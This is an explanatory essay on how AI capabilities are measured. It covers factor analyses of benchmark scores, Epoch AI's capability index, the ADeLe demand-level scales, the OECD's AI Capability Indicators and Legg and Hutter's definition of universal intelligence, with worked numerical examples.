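In every column, the slope times the difference between A's capability and the difficulty is 2, so the columns fit any test data equally well. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius, and it makes no sense to say that A is twice as capable as B.

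Even the equal steps are partly a convention, because they depend on choosing a formula that subtracts difficulty from capability. An equivalent formula, P = C^a / (C^a + D^a), uses the exponential of each capability and difficulty in the first column, so 1 becomes 2.7 and 2 becomes 7.4. It still gives A an 88% chance, but the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, which were equal on the original scale, become 4.7 and 12.7.

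A formula like this can also include several capabilities for each system, each weighted by how much it matters to the item. Factor analyses of AI scores are used to estimate how many capabilities the formula needs.

### The first analyses

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. They found that three factors explained 82% of the variation, and named these comprehension (33%), language modeling, meaning predicting the next word in a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Models that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

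Twenty-nine models is a small sample for factor analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on one standard fit index, below the usual minimum of 0.90. However, a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same three factors. The factors' names are less well supported, because a test of social bias and a test of common misconceptions both loaded heavily on "reasoning", while two tasks that required deductive logic loaded on it only weakly.

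Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face repository and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They had sorted their 12 tests in advance into four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. This structure failed because fitting it required negative variances, which are impossible. The data did fit a structure with one general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variation, and a weaker factor for reading and knowledge combined.

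Ilić and Gignac's results are some of the most direct evidence that divisions between human abilities may not carry over to machines, but they are limited because all 12 tests used text and several were very similar. The three measures of specialized knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so the analysis could hardly distinguish between them. The average correlation between all the tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of the difference to the reliability of the machine tests, some of which had thousands of questions. They called the factor they found "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence because the models might mainly be showing what they had learned.

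The three factors found by Burnell and colleagues in 2023 and the single factor found by Ilić and Gignac are less contradictory than they seem. The three factors correlated positively with each other, so a general factor could underlie them. Burnell and colleagues also included raw next-word prediction among their tasks. Ilić and Gignac did not test it, so a language-modeling factor could not have appeared in their results.

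Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, focused more on predicting performance than on naming dimensions. Kearns reports that, across 77 models and seven benchmarks, the first principal component explained about 80% of the variation and the first three explained 96.7%. Within a family of models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Using scores from weaker models, the researchers could predict how stronger ones would do on other tasks, including some on which performance had seemed to jump suddenly at a certain model size. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or model size alone, which suggests that a dimension can be useful without an agreed meaning.

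### How many dimensions newer scores support

Most later analyses also yielded one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), from the AI-progress research group Epoch AI, reports a weaker version of the same result on a more varied set of benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variation, and the second was barely larger than expected by chance. The second component had high weights on computer-use tests and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The analyst could not find a good name for it until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored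 highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Kearns found more structure in 19 reasoning and language tasks, for which parallel analysis suggested five factors. In an ordinary linear model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. It correlated with model size, and Kearns suspected it was largely a stand-in for size. Kearns proposed an alternative model that lets size influence the capabilities and uses an S-shaped curve for the scores. In that model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so none dominated.

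The S-shaped curve, rather than the correction for size, probably broke up the dominant factor, since a version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve changes which differences count as large, so that going from 95% to 98% on a task is as big a step as going from 50% to 72%. The apparent number of major dimensions in AI therefore depends partly on how the analyst converts percentages into capabilities, and the benchmark scores alone don't settle which conversion is right.

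*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks how much of the variation in benchmark scores the first component explains over time. Among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, it explained 90%. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering. The 64% comes from just four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor, so it doesn't establish that general ability is splitting up as models advance.

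Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialization hidden beneath the general factor, but most of that average results from the subtraction itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in a component, subtracting it leaves five remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so a model above expectation on one must be below it on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/4. It is more informative to look at which pairs still correlated positively. Competition mathematics did so with graduate-level science, and grade-school arithmetic with short programming tasks, which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

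These results broadly show one strong dimension and one or more weaker ones. The weaker ones vary between datasets, so they can't yet be treated as a list of AI's basic abilities. None of the analyses includes GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models' scores could have a different structure.

### Linking benchmarks into one index

If one dimension captures most of the variation, it can serve as a common scale for systems that never took the same tests. This would help when a test is saturated, meaning that systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI maintains a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both apply the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

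Systems that have taken two benchmarks link them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 88% on it. The middle model also scores 12% on a hard benchmark, where a new model scores 50%. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the middle model's is 2. The middle model's 12% implies that the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above its capability, at 4. The new model scored 50% on that benchmark, so its capability is also 4. The old and new models have no test in common, but the formula predicts that the new one would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old one 2% on the hard one. Without the middle model, the data would not determine how far apart the old and new models are.

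Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 179 models from their scores on 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. These numbers mean little by themselves, so they suggest using the distance between two familiar models as a unit. For example, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, was about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

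The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The fitted rate roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. This may be a real acceleration, but the same method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

#### What the index shows now

The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses different anchors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to those two, with a 90% interval. These anchors require neither a human test-taker nor a finished AGI, but the index has no maximum and no value on it represents AGI.

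The index can be translated back into expected scores. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

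At 160, the formula gives 96% on the first edition of the ARC-AGI puzzles and 76% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. ARC-AGI separates models sharply over a narrow range and then saturates, while WeirdML remains informative beyond that range.

Epoch AI calls absolute values on the index meaningless but describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though this holds only within the chosen formula. Lewis (2026), in the forum post *General capability*, compares the index with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100, because the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the steps. Rankings and large gaps on the index are much safer to rely on than claims that progress in one period was exactly twice as fast as in another.

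#### What the index leaves out

A single number can't describe the abilities of a specialized model. Epoch AI warns that a model can excel in its own field and still get a low index value, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating photographs, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. Their formula still explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, so such exceptions don't dominate the results.

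People would be harder than models to place on a single capability scale. Suppose a person gets 30% on graduate science questions and 95% on visual puzzles, while a model gets 90% and 40%. The model would need the higher capability value to fit the science scores but the lower one to fit the puzzle scores, so no pair of values can reproduce both results, whatever the benchmarks' difficulties and positive slopes. This is a problem for any "human level" line drawn across a chart of the index.

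The index omits speed, price, and benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head votes. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only part of the work that matters economically. Very hard new benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well enough on them to show where the curve begins to rise. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence on the result, even though the questions would be the same.

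Four-fifths of the table is missing, and not at random. Some scores come from developers, who may choose to report tests on which their models do well. Epoch AI tries to counter this by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. It also notes that developers can optimize for well-known benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may do so more aggressively. If so, the index would understate the gap between open and proprietary models.

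### Why scores rise together

A general factor describes how scores correlate without explaining why. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the much stronger claim that a single capacity causes it. Psychologists have had the same dispute for over a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any common capacity if they draw on overlapping sets of small, independent abilities. If each test uses a random half of a very large set of equally important abilities, any two tests will share about half of what they use, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

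AI scores correlate partly because new models are better than old ones. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated among models of the same year, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. If an equally large group of newer models averages 40 points higher on both, the correlation across the combined group is 0.8. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. It also reports that benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

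Release date and model size only partly explain why scores on different tests are correlated. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks, but after Krakauer removed the trend, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variation. This component did not depend on one unusual system, since leaving out any single model changed its direction by less than six degrees. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models released at the same time can still differ in the quality of their training data or in how much their developers spent, and either difference could improve many scores at once.

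Epoch AI contrasts two possible explanations for why scores correlate across benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores could look nearly the same in both worlds. The difference matters greatly for a proto-AGI, because a rising index would be good evidence of progress on untested abilities only in the deep world.

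The component that distinguished Claude is slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data also suggests this, though they might spend the money even if skills transferred well. A better test would be a benchmark of something very unusual that no model had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep view. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

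### Capabilities that cannot appear

The choice of benchmarks limits the extracted dimensions even more than the choice of models does. No statistical method can recover a capability that no benchmark tests, and the 2023 paper by Burnell and colleagues gives creative writing as an example. HELM was designed to test many abilities, but its tasks yielded only three factors, which could mean that language models have a simple structure or that the tasks were too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also found few factors, in its case only one, and favors the second explanation, which it uses to argue for tests of more basic cognitive abilities.

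Factor analysis misses any ability on which all the tested systems do equally well or badly, however important the ability is and even if the data include a test of it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so a factor analysis of those two models would have missed one of their most serious shared weaknesses. The method works for abilities on which current systems differ, but the abilities a proto-AGI still lacks may well be ones that all current systems lack.

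The extracted dimensions also depend on which systems are in the data. If Anthropic had never existed, the second component in Epoch AI's data would probably have looked different or fallen below the level of chance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* criticizes all three early analyses for this dependence and for having to interpret their factors afterwards. It instead defines each dimension in advance by what tasks demand, so that a system's level does not depend on which other systems exist.

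## Scales that describe what a task demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from the questions on a test rather than from a table of scores. Lexin Zhou and colleagues presented it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that was published in Nature in 2026. They rate how much of each capability a question requires, called its *demand level*, and then find the level at which a given system begins to fail. Because demand levels don't depend on which systems are tested, a system's result doesn't change when stronger systems appear.

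### The rubrics and who applies them

ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven of them describe cognitive capabilities:

- attention
- verbal comprehension and verbal expression
- forming concepts and abstractions
- three kinds of metacognition: spotting relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking, and knowing what one knows
- modeling other minds
- logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning
- spatial and physical reasoning

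Five more scales cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two measure what makes a question harder without requiring more of any capability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that a similar question has appeared in books, tests or online. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need. If an exam counts ten easy additions as one question, a system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

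A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess will be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions per level. Zhou and colleagues suggest, for example, that one well-known puzzle might be level 4 for modeling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it.

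People would need far too long to rate thousands of questions on 18 scales, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did it, producing 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions. To check these ratings, five members of the research team rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings were two or more levels apart and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

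The index of agreement compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would produce, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good enough. The human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussions, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final consensus averaged 0.86. The supplement to the Nature version reports 0.83 for another large model, DeepSeek-V3, and 0.74 for a much smaller Llama model.

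These are good results, but the human raters all co-wrote the paper, and other people might apply the rubrics differently. Agreement also shows only that people and models apply a rubric in the same way, not that the rubric captures the capability it names. The best evidence on that is how well the ratings predict success.

### Reading off a capability level

Here is how the method measures what Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, can do with natural science.

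1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural-science knowledge. About 3,785 of the 16,108 questions qualify.
2. Group these questions by level and calculate the share that the model answers correctly in each group.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. This is the curve of item response theory, but fitted to one system and many questions.
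4. Find the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. For this model it is 4.3.

A capability of 4.3 means a 50% chance of success on questions at level 4.3, a better chance at level 3 and a worse one at level 5.

The model's performance on the selected questions was 62% correct. If someone added hundreds of copies of the 699 level-5 questions to the test, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the success rate within each level and the capability estimate of 4.3 would stay the same.

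This estimate doesn't use any other AI system's results, but it still depends somewhat on the choice of questions. The first step allows ties, so a level-5 question about chemistry may also require level-5 logic, and a model may fail it because of the logic. According to the Nature supplement, the estimates depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection.

Estimates for strong models also depend on an assumed data point. Zhou and colleagues set every system's success rate to zero at level 20 and give this point half of the total weight when they fit the curve. If a model still answers most level-5 questions correctly, the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond any question it has faced, so its capability level has to be extrapolated partly from the assumed point.

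### Predicting which questions a system will fail

If tasks and systems are on the same scales, comparing them should predict failures. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four capabilities. The bottom row of this table applies the S-shaped curve, with a slope of 1, to each difference.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
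| Difference | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of success if only this capability mattered | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

They predict failure because the second capability is too low. The profile also suggests that improving that capability or simplifying that part of the task would help, while improving the third capability would not.

This reasoning assumes that strengths can't make up for a weakness. If the weakest capability decides the outcome, the chance of success is 12%. The Nature supplement tries a simple formula that averages the chances instead. The geometric mean of the four chances is 52% and the ordinary mean is 67%, so with either average the system would be more likely to succeed than to fail. The profile alone doesn't determine which rule is right for a particular task.

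For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate machine-learning forecaster for each of 15 language models. Each forecaster uses a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. The models were six from OpenAI, ranging from the old Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1, five versions of Llama 3, and four small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

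They compared it with two forecasters that work from the text of the question. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to make these forecasts. The other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Each score below is the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen success a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

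| What was new to the forecaster | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the individual questions | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The demand-level scores are from the Nature version and differ from the preprint's by at most 0.001. The other two columns are from the preprint. The untrained averaging formula reached 0.757 at best.

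On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than the fine-tuned Llama at telling successes from failures, though training a predictor on them took four seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics chip. They did better than Llama on new material, where the word embeddings became useless. Their forecast probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on unseen benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. This is fairly strong evidence that the demand levels capture something general about what makes questions hard.

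The advantage of forecasts based on demand levels was much smaller for the models that most resemble today's. In the preprint's tests on unseen benchmarks, these forecasts scored 0.826 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.740 for forecasts made by the fine-tuned Llama. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the collection has too few questions hard enough for reasoning models. That is plausible, but confirming it would require harder questions.

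Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure probably comes from the preprint's scores for those models on familiar tasks, 0.882 and 0.870, which are not percentages of correct forecasts. For example, o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted that it would succeed would be right 84% of the time but score only 0.5 on the measure in the table.

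### Profiles of tests and models

Rating a benchmark's questions also shows what the benchmark measures. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of levels that they could hardly detect improvement. Both are failures of construct validity, and an evaluator can find them before running any models.

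The Nature supplement uses the ratings to clarify a public argument over whether language models can reason. A small DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solves nearly all the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it solves 61.8% of the easy half and only 13.3% of the hard half. These results could be cited on either side of that argument. Most problems in the easy half require level-3 logical and quantitative reasoning, while more of those in the hard half require level 4. The model's own ability is close to these levels, where a small increase in demand causes a large drop in success.

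Harder tests don't always demand more reasoning. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version that asks for a number and another that asks for a proof. The RIMO paper attributed the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the supplement's ratings, the proofs mostly required more skill in understanding and writing text, and more monitoring of one's own thinking. The two versions were also graded differently.

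The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modeling other minds. In both model families compared by size, the largest model did little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale. Benchmark percentages would show this less clearly, because they flatten out near 100% anyway.

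### The people behind the levels

Zhou and colleagues call the scales absolute, which is true in the sense that a new AI model doesn't change anyone's level. But the unit still comes from people, because the scales define a task's difficulty by how few people can do it.

The rule concerns random samples of people, with ten times as many people at each level. A question belongs to level *l* if a sample of 10^*l* people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. If *p* is the share of all people who can answer the question, this requires

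1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95, with n = 10^l

At level 3 the sample has 1,000 people, and solving for *p* gives 0.3%, or three people in a thousand.

The preprint assigns each question the *highest* level that meets this condition, which can't be what its authors meant. If 1,000 people almost certainly include someone who can answer, so do 10,000 and 100,000, and there is no highest level. The rule makes sense with the *lowest* level instead. The Nature supplement restates the rule without using either word. With "lowest", the levels imply these success rates:

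| Level | Share of people who can answer | The paper's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% or more | – |
| 1 | 26% to 95% | Everyone |
| 2 | 3% to 26% | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1 in 10,000 |

The rule of thumb in the last column is based on education levels. For the knowledge scales, the researchers matched levels 1 to 5 to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. They used statistics on how many people reach each stage to estimate that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) could answer a question at level *l*, and then applied the same tenfold drop per level to all the other scales. From level 2 upward, the rule of thumb fits the corrected sampling rule well.

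However, no sample of people took the test. The people who wrote the rubrics used the success rates as a guide, and GPT-4o then rated the questions from the rubrics' descriptions. Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the rule. Most children can solve the puzzle about Sally's marble by the age of five or so, but its level 4 rating implies that at most three people in a thousand can. A four-option question asks about a celebrity whose reputation suffers from gossip whether or not she responds to it. The human raters and GPT-4o all put it at level 5 for modeling other minds, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. The rule must be meant to exclude lucky guesses, since random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, but it is still hard to believe that fewer than one person in 3,000 could work out the answer.

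So "level 4" may stand for very different degrees of rarity on different scales. This weakens the claim that the scales are commensurate, meaning that a 4 in logic can be compared with a 4 in social cognition. Romero and colleagues' goal of norms for the world's population would require data on how people actually perform, which ADeLe lacks.

The human unit also stops working at the top of the scale. By the rule of thumb, about eight people alive could answer a level-10 question, and at level 11 the expected number is less than one. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which no mathematician had done. Counting the people who succeed can't determine the level of such a task. Researchers could extend the scale by describing harder tasks, but they would need another reason to call one level 11 rather than level 14.

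### Whether level 6 is twice level 3

Zhou and colleagues designed the scales as ratio scales, on which a level-6 question demands twice as much as a level-3 question. They interpret this to mean that doubling the level is supposed to halve the log-odds of success, which are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success, positive above it and negative below it.

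On the method's fitted curves, each additional level subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of success, so the levels behave like an interval scale. For a system with a capability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 2 at level 2, 0 at level 4 and −4 at level 8. These curves are inconsistent with the log-odds halving each time the level doubles, because a positive number stays positive however often it is halved. If a system had a better than even chance at level 2, it would also have one at levels 4, 8 and 16, and its chance would never reach the 50% that defines its capability.

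Rarity could provide a ratio scale. Suppose one person in 10^*l* can answer a question at level *l*. Everyone could then answer at level 0, which would be a true zero. One person in a thousand could answer at level 3 and one in a million at level 6, so answering a level-6 question would be as rare as answering two unrelated level-3 questions. The actual rule of thumb is one level off, since everyone succeeds at level 1. Under that rule, one person in 100 succeeds at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6, but the chance of two unrelated level-3 successes is one in 10,000. Subtracting one from each level would fix the arithmetic, but the scale would then measure rarity among people, making its human anchor explicit.

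For now, it is safest to treat the ratings as ordered categories. GPT-4o assigns whole numbers by matching questions to descriptions, and nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. This doesn't make the predictions worse, because the forecaster can predict well from the order alone.

### Where the questions are missing

The collection has the same gaps as the benchmarks it was assembled from. A third of the questions come from a single source, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. All are text questions with answers that a program can check, so the collection doesn't test navigation, conversation or long projects.

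Modeling other minds has the least coverage. Most of the benchmarks didn't require it, and Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 relevant questions. They advise caution about their finding that reasoning models are better at it. Even with more questions, picking the right answer about a celebrity's dilemma would be a narrow test of social cognition, because social cognition also involves dealing with people who respond. On questions where spatial reasoning was the leading demand, success did not fall as that demand rose, so there is little evidence so far that the spatial reasoning scale measures difficulty.

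Very hard questions are scarce too. The scales themselves can't saturate because they have no upper limit, but the collection of questions is already close to saturation, with o1 scoring 84% on it. The preprint proposes adding a second rubric that would sort the questions now labeled "5 or above" into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond. Only those questions would need new ratings.

The 15 profiled models are all old. Microsoft mentions GPT-5 alongside o1 as a reasoning model that improves on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but still does worse as demands increase. It gives no capability levels for GPT-5. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence offers the questions and rubrics to anyone who wants to test another model, and asks for the results. A profile of a current system would be very useful, but without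 harder questions much of it would be extrapolated.

### Levels described by experts

The OECD, the intergovernmental organization that runs the PISA school tests, has taken a less mathematical approach. Its AI Capability Indicators divide human skills into nine domains and describe five levels in each. Groups of specialists wrote the descriptions and judged how far AI had come. Two of the domains, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern robots. These are the ratings for the other seven:

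| Domain | Level | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Extensive world knowledge, weaker reasoning and learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o has a good social memory but no body or sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 1 to 3 | Language models understand problems in everyday words (3) but reliably solve only simple kinds (1) |
| Creativity | 3 | Some outputs are valuable, new and surprising |
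| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have basic but not advanced self-assessment |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Models generalize but don't learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | The highest level at which systems work robustly |

The OECD completed these ratings in November 2024 and published them as a beta version. It said in *From PISA to AI* that the ratings needed updating and that it planned to update them in early 2026. Some of the judgments are outdated. For example, the creativity experts wrote that language models seemed unable to advance human thought, which is hard to defend after Sol's proof.

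Experts can describe abilities for which no good benchmark exists, such as judging when to interrupt a group, so the indicators cover social life much better than ADeLe does. But each level combines several abilities that a machine may not have together. The problem-solving experts couldn't give language models a single level, because the models met part of the description of level 3 and failed part of level 2. ChatGPT's low social rating is partly due to its lack of a body, which has little to do with how well it understands people. ADeLe avoids this problem by using separate scales.

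The standard of comparison also changes between domains, so the same level can represent an ordinary human ability in one and an exceptional ability in another. Level 5 in vision means seeing as well as a person. In creativity, the general population is at level 4, and only world-class creators reach level 5.

The evidence behind the ratings also varies. The vision experts examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and placed half of the 120 at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory is based on an analysis of how systems are designed, without any test scores. For metacognition, Kexin Jiang Chen and José Hernández-Orallo, who is also one of ADeLe's authors, estimated the demands of individual benchmark questions and compared them with models' results, much as ADeLe does.

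Even that scale shows how hard it is to describe a level in words. Its example for level 5 is an assistant that has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar and email it to Jason. Its example for level 1 is a robot that must work out whether it can cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests, and how long that will take. The levels are supposed to rate only the self-monitoring a task requires, but many readers would probably rank these two tasks the other way round.

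The OECD (2026) has since used the indicators to estimate how exposed occupations are to AI. It finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. Verbal descriptions suit this purpose because an analyst can compare them directly with what a job involves.

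## Measures based on environments, learning efficiency and task length

ADeLe's levels depend on how rare an ability is among people, so they lose their meaning for tasks no person can do. Some researchers have looked for units that don't come from human test norms. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the lengths of computer programs, François Chollet used how efficiently a system learns, and the research nonprofit METR used the working time a task requires. Each approach gives a system a single score, which people still influence, though sometimes only by choosing a programming language.

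### Intelligence across all computable environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

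The rewards define the goal, so almost any game, puzzle or exam can serve as an environment. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the agent's results in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, formally a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose behavior a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
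- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Which of two agents is better can depend on how much the distant future counts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter didn't want to fix that weighting themselves, so they limited the total reward in each environment and let the environment determine how it is spread over time.

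The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next term. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the weights would need another justification.

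#### A calculation with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist. The first rewards the agent for pressing "up", the second rewards it for alternating between "up" and "down", and the third is chess. The program lengths and rewards below are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

| | Press "up" | Alternate | Chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 3 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | |
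| Weight | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.001 | |
| Reward of a chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Reward of a simple learner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Reward of a learner that remembers its last move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.141 |

The simple learner only tracks which button has given the highest reward. It scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.3, or about 0.122, more than a hundred times the chess specialist's result. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a simple learner because the chess computer can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. A learner that also remembers its previous move scores higher still, because it can alternate between buttons.

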